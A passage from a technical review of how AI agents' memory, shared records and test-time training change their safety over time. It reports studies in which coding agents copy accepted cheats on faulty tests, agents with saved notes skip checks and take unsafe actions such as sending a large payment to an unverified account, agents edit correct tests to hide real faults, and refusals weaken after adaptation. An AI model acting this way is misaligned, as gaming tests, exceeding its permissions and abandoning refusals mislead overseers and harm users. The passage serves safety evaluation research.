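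The record seems to have encouraged cheating both by showing that it was permitted and by showing how to do it. After a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission mattered. But in a test where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting bad work therefore only partly solves the problem if other agents can still read it.

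Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see six neighbours' unlabelled code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. In small teams, a warning was much less effective if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

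The habit did not always last. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

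Models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model was much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from teammates' code, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat.

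### Notes that outlive the session

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that written notes are less safe than Vaid's result might suggest. They had agents do harmless jobs and write their own notes, then started fresh sessions with those notes loaded.

In one set of experiments, an agent asked for permission during a trivial coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent later faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which a quick check or a question to the user would have revealed a problem. Without notes from the earlier chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped this step and took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. In one case, an agent that had noted not to ask for confirmation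 sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent's use of memory can overgeneralise a user's request. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the user's original request applies, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory covers. *Write-time* overgeneralisation means that the memory covers situations outside $\text{sc}(H)$. *Read-time* overgeneralisation means that the agent applies the memory outside $\text{sc}(m)$. A raw transcript of the original session has $\text{sc}(m) = \text{sc}(H)$, so any harm it causes must come from read-time overgeneralisation.

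In the permission experiments, transcripts alone raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, and notes usually raised it further. Researchers rated 599 of the notes and found that 93% were broader than what the user had said. Another experiment shows more clearly that writing notes can contribute to the problem. Agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then encountered a correct test that had caught a real fault, such as a broken access check. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault 3% of the time without memory, 1% with transcripts and 82% with its own notes.

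Notes from the same kind of work also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, the set of problems with faulty tests from which Vaid took his tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, but the rate for the more capable Fable 5 barely changed, from 18% to 19%. Vaid's notes may have had less effect because they came from a single session, while these notes came from ten and often recorded a general rule, such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the code.

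A harmful note is easy to delete but may be hard to recognise. How broad a note looked did not consistently predict how unsafely the agent behaved, so reading the notes cannot replace testing an agent that has them. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models, on tasks they had designed to expose this kind of failure, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

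### Refusals before and after memory accumulates

Memory can also weaken a model's refusals of plainly harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a Qwen3-Coder-480B coding agent that distilled strategies from its past work and reused them. They gave it requests for malicious code, first with no memory and then after three rounds of ordinary software tasks.

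| | Before | After memory accumulates | After, with a warning about memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The drop in refusals overstates the rise in harm, because after three rounds about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Still, the agent had gone from refusing almost every request to producing harmful code for one in five, and its memory came only from routine programming. The warning in the last column, which told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, only partly reversed this change.

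The comparison did not control for prompt length, and the agent with memory had more text in its prompt. *When Refusals Fail* suggests that this alone could change how often it refused. Testing the agent with an equally long prompt of unrelated programming advice would have shown how much of the decline came from the distilled strategies.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. An evaluator who tested the agent at rounds 10 and 50 would have seen no sign of the change. This result comes from one simulation with ten test queries at each checkpoint, so the exact timing is unreliable.

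### Separating memory from a changing stream of tasks

An agent that becomes less safe over several months may have learned something bad, or its work may have become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They ran an email assistant through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, in chronological order from January 2000 to August 2001, and counted violations such as disclosing private information. The total rose steadily for an agent with memory, but it also rose for an agent without memory.

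The memoryless agent could not have learned anything, so the researchers attribute its rising total of violations to the emails, which became more numerous and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. The rise alone does not show that violations became more frequent, because a running total can never fall. Without the memoryless agent for comparison, an evaluator could easily have blamed memory for all the violations.

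Their solution is a *trigger-probe* design, which keeps the test questions fixed and varies only the memory:

1. Start with an empty memory and replay the first $\ell$ interactions.
2. Freeze a copy of the memory so that the agent can read it but not change it.
3. Run the same set of test requests (the probes) against the frozen copy.
4. Run each probe again on the same model with no memory.
5. Repeat with a larger $\ell$.

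The copy has to be read-only because otherwise the agent could remember the first probe when it answered the second. A violation counts as memory-induced only if the agent with memory behaves unsafely, the memoryless one behaves safely, and the researchers can trace the unsafe content to something in the memory. If $U(x,\ell)$ is 1 when probe $x$ meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise, the memory-induced violation rate is the average over the set of probes $\mathcal{T}$,

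$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U(x,\ell).$$

The tracing step matters because model outputs are random. If memory had no effect, and each agent misbehaved independently on 20% of runs, the agent with memory would be the only one to misbehave in 16% of pairs. Chance alone would not make $q(\ell)$ rise with $\ell$, so the trend in $q(\ell)$ is better evidence that memory causes violations than its level is. The measure also ignores cases where memory prevents a violation, so it doesn't give the net effect of memory on safety.

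Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight kinds of memory on the Enron emails and on two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar. With most of them, $q(\ell)$ rose as memory accumulated. In the simulated offices, systems that search their whole history reached 30% to 50%, while a system that keeps only recent interactions stayed at about 10% to 20%. The upward trend usually remained after shuffling the interactions, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order. The main probe set consisted of requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these figures do not estimate how often violations occur in practice. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

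Some of the violations came from the agent's summaries. In one example, the agent had seen that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and it stored these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent answered £20,000, which appeared in neither of the original emails.

The researchers also tested agents with access to a user's files and credentials. Each probe included a workflow note that could lead the agent to expose a password, and the researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated memory around it. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposure became more common as the memory grew to 20,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, a difference of four cases with 20 probes.

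*MemEvoBench*, by Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives agents a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries, then tests them in three rounds and adds each answer to the memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. For some models, the researchers ran the same questions without memory, and here too this control changes how to read the results. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in each round, without the simulated user's feedback.

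| Task and model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27%, 32%, 21% | 67%, 55%, 55% |
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 51%, 72%, 67% | 85%, 92%, 90% |
| Tool-based tasks, Qwen3-32B | 78%, 83%, 89% | 77%, 87%, 89% |

Misleading memories had a large effect on the question-answering tasks and almost none on the tool-based ones. In the last row, the unsafe rate rises by about the same amount with and without memory, so the later tasks were probably just harder. The with-memory column alone would have looked like a steady decline in safety, which is the same problem as with the Enron emails.

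The effect of biased feedback is easier to isolate because the researchers can compare the same round with and without it. In the third round of questions, feedback raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate from 55% to 80% and GPT-5's from 59% to 78%. When Gemini had a web search tool and a tool to correct its memories, its rate fell to 14% without feedback and 30% with it. Because the researchers planted the misleading entries, *MemEvoBench* measures how vulnerable a model is to bad memories, not how often an agent would acquire them. The models tested are also old.

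### What a test from an empty start leaves out

Most evaluations start each test with an empty memory and little in the context beyond the task. Let $R(z)$ be the rate of misbehaviour when the system starts from state $z$, meaning everything in its context and memory. The usual test estimates $R(\varnothing)$, the rate from an empty state. Users experience

$$\mathbb{E}_z[R(z)],$$

the average over the states that occur in deployment. Suppose $R(\varnothing)$ is 0.1%, but 2% of sessions start from a state in which the rate is 50%. The average is then about 1.1%, eleven times the tested figure.

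Testing a system with empty memory can also understate what it can do. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that agents whose memory grew over a series of tasks gradually overtook agents without memory. The memory system that does best in a short test may not be the best after months of use. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a small study of six users, the ranking of two memory systems reversed over time. A test that ended in the first week would have favoured one system, but by the ninth week the other did at least as well for all six users.

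Evaluators can fill part of the gap by testing from selected states. An evaluator of coding agents could add an accepted cheat to the shared record, as Vaid did, or load notes from a routine session, as Liang and colleagues did. Such tests can show that a dangerous state exists, but estimating how often users will reach it requires records from real use or long simulations.

Evaluators may also struggle to know which memories to test. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which a user's truthful personal details made a harmful request look legitimate. It also describes research in which individually harmless memories became harmful in combination. Checking each memory separately would miss harmful combinations, and 100 stored memories form 4,950 pairs and over 160,000 groups of three.

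Some memory designs may need less testing than others. In a small test in *Ground Truth First*, a memory system that recorded who made each claim resisted every planted false instruction, as did a raw transcript, while systems that stored claims as plain facts did not. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the same text can be harmless as a quotation but harmful as an example to follow. It also fits the damage that notes and summaries did in the other studies, since both tend to omit where information came from and when it applies.

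Even so, testing from realistic states requires many model responses. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions. At that rate, a simulated office with 4,000 interactions requires 800 responses for one type of memory and one history, not counting the runs without memory.

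## Training on the task at inference time

Test-time training (TTT) changes a model's weights, unlike a stored memory, which changes only what the model reads. In TTT, the system receives a task, trains for a few steps on it or on related material, and answers with the updated weights.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) traces the idea of training on the task at inference time to the 1970s, when statisticians began fitting a separate regression around each point they wanted to predict. A model that trains after a question arrives only has to handle that question, rather than every question anyone might ask, as a fixed model must.

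### One cycle

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write a cycle of TTT as

$$\theta' = \mathcal{T}(\theta, D; \lambda).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $D$ for the data the system trains on, and $\lambda$ for settings such as the number and size of the training steps. The operator $\mathcal{T}$ is usually a few steps of gradient descent. Each step computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when the model predicts $D$ badly, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

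$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D;\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The system then draws its answer from $p_{\theta'}$ and restores $\theta$ before the next query. To save memory, researchers often train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system adds to the original ones. Resetting then means deleting the adapter.

Because the system resets, ordinary testing still works if the evaluator tests the whole cycle. Testing $\theta$ alone is not enough, because the system never uses those weights to answer users.

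### Where the training data comes from

The simplest choice of $D$ is the prompt itself. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$, so training makes the prompt's text more probable and requires no supplied answer. The system can also train on passages that resemble the prompt, which it finds by searching a large collection, often the model's original training data.

If the task comes with worked examples, the system can train on them too. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) turned each set of examples into practice tasks by hiding the answer to one example at a time and showing the others in full.

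Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For some problems, a computer can measure the score directly, such as the running time of a program. For questions without such a score, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise.

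| Training data | What the training rewards | When the system drops the updates |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself | Predicting the prompt's text | After each answer |
| Retrieved passages | Predicting the passages' text | After each answer |
| Worked examples | Giving the answers supplied | Usually after each task |
| Unlabelled questions | Agreeing with the majority vote | Not between questions |
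| One problem with an automatic score | Scoring highly | After the problem |

Majority-vote training does not fit the reset cycle. Zuo and colleagues trained each model on all the questions in a benchmark, going over them up to 80 times, so what a model learned from one question affected its answers to the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues would call this a parameter-based system while training continues. Long runs can also make a model forget what it knew. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a cache to reduce this forgetting.

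### Gains from worked examples

The best-known early success was on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic puzzles, after which it solved 18.3% of the 400 public test puzzles. The model solved 47.1% when they trained a separate adapter for each puzzle and took a vote over rotated and flipped copies of the puzzle. The same procedure brought another team's model to 53.0%.

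Adding a system that writes programs raised the score to about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a set of hidden puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that Llama may have been trained on the public ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% in the same comparison, so these results now matter mainly as evidence of how TTT works.

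The gain depended heavily on how the researchers built $D$. In a smaller test, leaving out the transformed copies of the puzzles cut the number solved by 55%. Training on the examples one at a time, instead of as practice tasks, cut it by 38%. An evaluator who only roughly reproduces a product's training procedure could therefore miss much of what the product can do.

A second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, allows a cleaner comparison with in-context learning because both methods used the same ten examples per task. The model scored 50.5% with the examples in its prompt and 57.8% after also training on them. TTT improved accuracy by at least 2 percentage points on 12 of the 27 tasks and reduced it by at least that much on two. One of those two was evaluating logical expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

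The training budget also affects the score. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested two small networks on ARC, resetting them after each puzzle. They compared about 5,000 training presentations per example with about 100,000. The larger budget raised the score in all 20 comparisons, with a median gain of 6.1 points for one network and 5.4 for the other, but took more than ten times as much computing time. Using more transformed copies while keeping the total number of presentations fixed usually raised one network's score and lowered the other's.

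Earlier training made little difference for one of the networks. Its best pretrained version solved 40.0% of the puzzles, while a version that started from random weights and learned each puzzle from its few examples solved 35.5%. An evaluator who examined the second version before it received a puzzle would have seen only random weights. Each figure comes from a single run, but 35.5% is too far above zero to be noise.

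### Majority votes as a reward

Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model could do better than the original model's majority vote, probably because the votes improved as the model did. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved only from 1.9% to 2.5%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

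Wang and colleagues explain why results can vary so much. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose the model is right with probability $\rho$ on each attempt. If $\rho$ differs from one half by at least $\gamma$, the chance that a vote among $m$ attempts fails to pick the answer the model favours is at most

$$e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

More votes therefore make the result more stable, but it may still be wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 votes will be correct about 98% of the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong just as reliably, and training will then make the model give the wrong answer more often. The system generally cannot detect this without outside information, because a wrong answer can win by as large a margin as a right one.

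When many answers are possible, a model can learn from questions it usually gets wrong, as long as the correct answer is its most common one. It learns nothing useful from questions where a wrong answer is more common.

### Training on a single unsolved problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied TTT to research problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on one problem for 50 rounds. In each round, the model makes 512 attempts, most of which build on promising earlier solutions, and the system updates the weights according to the scores. A run costs about $500. At the end, the researchers keep the best solution and no longer need the trained model.

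Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which is the wrong goal when only the best attempt counts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues maximise

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

instead, where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the highest scores. Compare a strategy that always scores 0.5 with one that scores 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The safe strategy has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.27. With $\beta = 20$, the risky one wins by 15.7 to 10.

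The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier results and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without any training, which is as many attempts as TTT-Discover makes.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
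| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat independent attempts on every problem in the table and set a new record on all but the second inequality. On another chip-programming task, its programs were not significantly better than the top human entry.

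Independent attempts are a weak control, however, because TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. The researchers tested training and reuse separately on the H100 task. Independent attempts produced a program that ran in 5,352 microseconds, and training without reuse was barely faster, at 5,274. Reuse without training reached 2,061, and the two together reached 1,203. Most of the improvement therefore came from reuse, which does not change the weights, but only the combination beat the human record. Training on the average reward, with reuse, reached only 1,986. Each figure is the runtime of the best program from a single run, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

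Favouring the best attempts may lead the model to abandon an approach that looks poor at first. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by training a small extra network to predict how the model's internal state will change as it writes. The training adds a bonus for exploring where the prediction is inaccurate and the model has departed from its most likely next token.

They tested training with and without the bonus on models with 8 to 235 billion parameters and averaged three runs. The bonus improved results on five of six mathematical tasks at every size and tied on the sixth. The largest gain was 18.3%, on a matrix problem with the biggest model. The score for removing noise from cell data rose by up to 10.8%. But for most tasks, the researchers chose the strength of the bonus using results on those same tasks, which favours the new method. They also do not report how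 much the three runs varied.

Their tables also show that a good search with a frozen model can match or beat TTT without the bonus. With 8 billion parameters, one such search scored 0.712 on a cell dataset where task-only training scored 0.647. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that, across two discovery frameworks, three models and five tasks, a frozen model with an evolving memory found better solutions than existing weight-update methods and needed less computation. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) offers a possible reason. Larger weight updates raised the average score on a circle-packing problem, but the best score was highest with no updates.

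TTT performs much better than sampling a model independently, but it is still unclear whether it performs much better than other ways to use the same computation. An evaluator who uses TTT to draw out a model's abilities can't assume that it shows the limit of those abilities.

Learning can also happen outside the main model. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to propose changes of strategy, which a large frozen model turns into working code. An auditor who checked only that the large model's weights were unchanged could miss what the system had learned.

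### Why specialising can help

In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why training on retrieved passages can help even when the model has already seen them. They argue that even large models are too small to represent everything well, so a few steps of training on similar material let the model give up some accuracy elsewhere to gain some on the current question.

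In their theory, the correct output depends on a very large number $d_1$ of concepts, of which only $s$ are active for any one input. The model has only $d_2$ features, far fewer than $d_1$, so concepts have to share features and interfere with each other. The theory then makes three assumptions:

- Inputs with similar features also have similar concepts.
- A few concepts are enough to explain the correct outputs for all the neighbours of a test input.
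- Training on those neighbours finds a solution that uses only a few concepts, even though nothing explicitly tells it to.

Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the squared error after training on $k$ neighbours is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2 s \log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the neighbours' labels. The total number of concepts enters only through a logarithm, so a small model can still do well locally. For contrast, Hübotter and colleagues construct a case in which one model trained on everything has an average error of $1 - d_2/d_1$, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, that is 0.875. The case is deliberately simple, and it shows that a single model can fail in this way, not that real ones do so to this extent.

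Nobody can observe a model's true concepts, so the researchers estimated them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's features as a longer list of concepts with only a few active at a time. They applied it to the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The 50 nearest neighbours of a test image had about 180 active concepts between them, but a classifier restricted to about 40 did as well as one trained directly on the features. The two classifiers gave the same answer 89% of the time. These results support the last two assumptions, though only for one kind of image feature and for estimated concepts.

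The theory also predicts that TTT should help less as models grow, because a larger model has more room for every concept. Hübotter and colleagues found this pattern on handwritten digits, photographs and text. The largest language model they could train had 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much specialisation would help the largest current models. The theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the researchers warn that TTT may work badly if labels are noisy or any of the assumptions fails.

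Training a classifier for one test image can make it less accurate on others. One experiment measured this loss by running classifiers trained for single test images on the whole test set. On ImageNet, accuracy was 78.3% without TTT, 79.4% when each image had its own classifier, and 77.0% when a classifier trained for one image was used on all of them. On handwritten digits, the figures were 98.6%, 99.0% and 36.4%. Users normally don't see this loss because the model is reset. But if training on one image can make a model temporarily misclassify most digits, similar training might also make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

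### Refusals after adapting on the prompt

Antonelli and colleagues tested this with 50 harmful requests and open-weight models of various sizes. In the mildest condition, the system trained briefly on the plain request, answered it ten times and then reset. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 4% to 17% on average. Nobody supplied a harmful answer or disguised the request. One plausible explanation is that the loss rewards predicting the request but not refusing it, so even a small update can weaken the refusal.

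The largest models barely changed. Llama 3 70B went from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B never rose above its original 2%. Larger models may be more resistant, but the researchers reused training settings from smaller models instead of tuning them separately for these. When they ran the same procedure through a commercial fine-tuning service, neither of the two models they tested, one of which has 120 billion parameters, gave any harmful answers.

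The effect on smaller models was uneven as well. Gemma 7B rose from 10% to 18% with one amount of training and fell below 10% with every other amount. The 8-point rise represents four of the 50 requests. Llama 3 8B was more consistent, rising from 2% to between 20% and 24% in three of four settings. An evaluator who tried only one setting could easily have found either no effect or a large one.

When an adversary chooses the training data, the damage to refusals is far greater, including in the largest models.

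Resetting the weights doesn't undo any of this, because the user already has the answer. It only protects the next user.

### Overfitted answers that fool judges

Training on one short text can also break a model. The model may repeat a phrase endlessly, copy the prompt or produce gibberish. Such output is useless to an attacker, but it often opens with an agreeable phrase that the model picked up in training, and automated judges tend to treat such an opening as a sign that the model has complied.

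Antonelli and colleagues added 50 of these broken outputs to 300 ordinary answers that people had already labelled. The judge, a large language model, wrongly called all 50 harmful, so its accuracy fell from 91% (273 of 300) to 78% (273 of 350). The size of the drop depends on the share of broken outputs. If half of all outputs were broken in this way, accuracy would be about 46%. An evaluator therefore can't correct other results by a fixed 13 points.

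A second check for whether the output is a real answer mostly solves the problem. Simple rules caught 45 of the 50 broken outputs, missing five that looked like well-organised instructions but contained unfilled placeholders. A language model caught all 50, but the first version of this check also rejected some real answers that the benchmark had cut short, which raised the number of undetected harmful answers from 6 to 26. A revised version that allowed for cut-off text avoided this and brought accuracy to 92.3%.

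Antonelli and colleagues count broken outputs as safe, and the figures above already include this correction. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but a model that produces gibberish has not refused. With slightly less training, the same model might have given a coherent answer. Evaluators can preserve this distinction by reporting refusals, harmful answers and broken outputs separately.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

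Weight updates do not always make a model more harmful. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) trained five small models on competition mathematics, with majority votes as the reward, then tested them on three sets of jailbreak prompts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the change in the share of harmful answers ranged from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 2. In the other comparison, the share fell from 35% to 5%. The models also improved at mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score, for example, rose from 24.0% to 37.7%.

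The result changed when the researchers mixed 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts into the mathematics. Harmful answers became more common in all three models they show, and the models gained less at mathematics. Khattar and colleagues think that the vote reinforces whatever a model already does, so training on ordinary instructions, which a model nearly always follows, strengthens compliance in general. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits Wang and colleagues' analysis of majority votes, in which training makes the most common answer more common whether it is right or wrong.

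Antonelli and colleagues trained models on the harmful request itself, while Khattar and colleagues trained them on mathematics and tested harmful requests afterwards. The two safety studies also measure harm differently. Khattar and colleagues report the share of answers that are harmful, and Antonelli and colleagues report the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in ten. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a rise from 4% to 17% on Antonelli and colleagues' measure would require the share of harmful answers to rise only from about 0.4% to 1.8%. Khattar and colleagues could not have distinguished a change that small from the ordinary variation in their results.

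The mixed-prompt experiment is also closer to how people use a deployed assistant, since few products receive only mathematics questions. If a product keeps its updates between questions, a safety test after a series of mathematics questions is weak evidence of how the product will behave after a week of ordinary requests.

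## What transductive learning theory guarantees

Test-time training adapts a model to the question it has been given, regardless of how well the adapted model would do on others. Learning theorists call this transductive learning, while inductive learning looks for a rule that works on all inputs. Vladimir Vapnik formulated the problem in 1982 and argued that someone who needs answers only for certain inputs shouldn't first solve the harder problem of finding a general rule. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, 1999) showed that estimating the answers directly can be more accurate than finding a rule first.

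Transductive learning theory is relevant to safety evaluators because some of its guarantees hold for any finite list of inputs, wherever the inputs came from. However, these guarantees depend on other conditions that safety tests often don't meet.

### The setting

In transductive learning, the learner gets a fixed list of $m+u$ inputs, each with a correct label it can't see. It is then given the labels of $m$ inputs chosen at random and predicts the other $u$ labels. Its error is the share of those predictions that are wrong. Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2004), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, point out that the inputs can be arbitrary, and that the only randomness is in which of them get labels.

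Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes a version with a single hidden label. An adversary chooses all $n$ points and their labels, but the hidden label is picked at random. Suppose the points lie on a plane, and the positive ones are exactly those inside some upright rectangle. The learner draws the smallest upright rectangle around the positive points it can see, and predicts "positive" only inside it. It is wrong only if the hidden point is positive and lies beyond all the other positive points in one of the four directions. At most four points can do that, so the chance of a mistake is at most $4/n$. A learner that picks an arbitrary rectangle consistent with the visible labels can be wrong every time.

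Dughmi also notes that transduction and induction are essentially equivalent when there is one test point and the rule can take any form. A procedure that turns training data and a question into an answer also defines a rule for answering every question, so an evaluator can treat a system that adapts to each query and then resets as a black box.

### Counting errors in a random half

Suppose a fixed rule makes $k$ errors on the whole list. The chance that none of them falls among the $m$ labelled points is

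$$\frac{\binom{m+u-k}{m}}{\binom{m+u}{m}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{u-i}{m+u-i}.$$

With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, each factor is about one half. The chance that every error falls among the unlabelled points is 6.2% if there are four errors and 3.1% if there are five. If the rule makes no errors on the labelled points, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it makes at most 4 on the rest. One error on the labelled points would raise this limit to 6. With 10,000 unlabelled points and no labelled errors, the limit is 31, or 0.31%, close to what the $3/n$ rule gives for independent trials.

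A learner usually chooses its rule after seeing the labels, and the more rules it can choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one looks perfect by luck. With 1,000 candidates, the chances of being misled by each must add up to at most 5%, which allows 0.005% per rule. A rule with 14 errors has a 0.0058% chance of making none on the labelled points, which is just over that allowance, while a rule with 15 has a 0.0029% chance, so the limit rises from 4 errors to 14.

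Specifying one rule out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the limit rose by 10 errors. The two numbers match because each extra bit doubles the number of rules, while each extra error roughly halves the chance that a rule looks perfect. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) relates many standard bounds to the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the inputs. If a system trains an adapter with a million 16-bit weights on the labelled points, the adapter has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so counting them gives no useful limit on errors among 1,000 points.

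### What the list of rules may depend on

The learner may look at all 2,000 inputs before it draws up its list of rules. The probabilities above come only from the random split, so the argument works for any list fixed before the split.

This can make the list much shorter. There are infinitely many rules of the form "positive above this threshold", but they can label 2,000 given numbers in only 2,001 ways, so the limit is 15 errors. Derbeko and colleagues also study learners that sort all the inputs into clusters and then use the labelled points to choose a label for each cluster. With ten clusters and two possible labels, there are 1,024 rules, and the limit is 14 errors.

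The list can't depend on the split. Suppose someone sees the split and then writes a list containing one rule that is right on every labelled point and wrong on every unlabelled one. The calculation for a single rule would give a limit of 4 errors, but this rule makes 1,000.

For test-time training, it therefore matters whether the system trains before or after the evaluator chooses which inputs to grade. Suppose the system trains on the text of all 2,000 inputs, and the evaluator then picks 1,000 at random to grade. The updated system counts as one fixed rule, so the limit is 4 errors even if the training changed billions of weights. If the system instead trains only on the 1,000 ungraded inputs, its weights depend on the split, so this calculation no longer applies.

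### What later bounds add

Counting gives every rule on the list equal weight. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead assign each rule a weight before the split and divide the 5% chance of failure among the rules in proportion to those weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for inductive guarantees.) If one of the 1,000 rules gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the limit for that rule falls from 14 errors to 5, while the limit for the others rises only to 15. Derbeko and colleagues prove transductive bounds of this kind, with weights that may depend on all the inputs.

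The paper's formulas are easier to interpret than the exact count but much looser. For a single rule with no errors on 1,000 labelled points, one formula allows an error rate of 5.5% on the rest, or 54 mistakes, while the exact count allows 4. The paper acknowledges that exact calculations are better in practice for small samples.

Stability bounds do not depend on the number of rules the learner can choose from. *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2009) bounds the gap between the learner's error on the labelled points and its error on the unlabelled points. The bound depends on $\beta$, a limit on how much the error on any point can change when one labelled point swaps places with an unlabelled one. With 1,000 points of each kind and squared errors between 0 and 1, the gap is at most about 11 percentage points for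 $\beta = 0.001$. For $\beta = 0.02$, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

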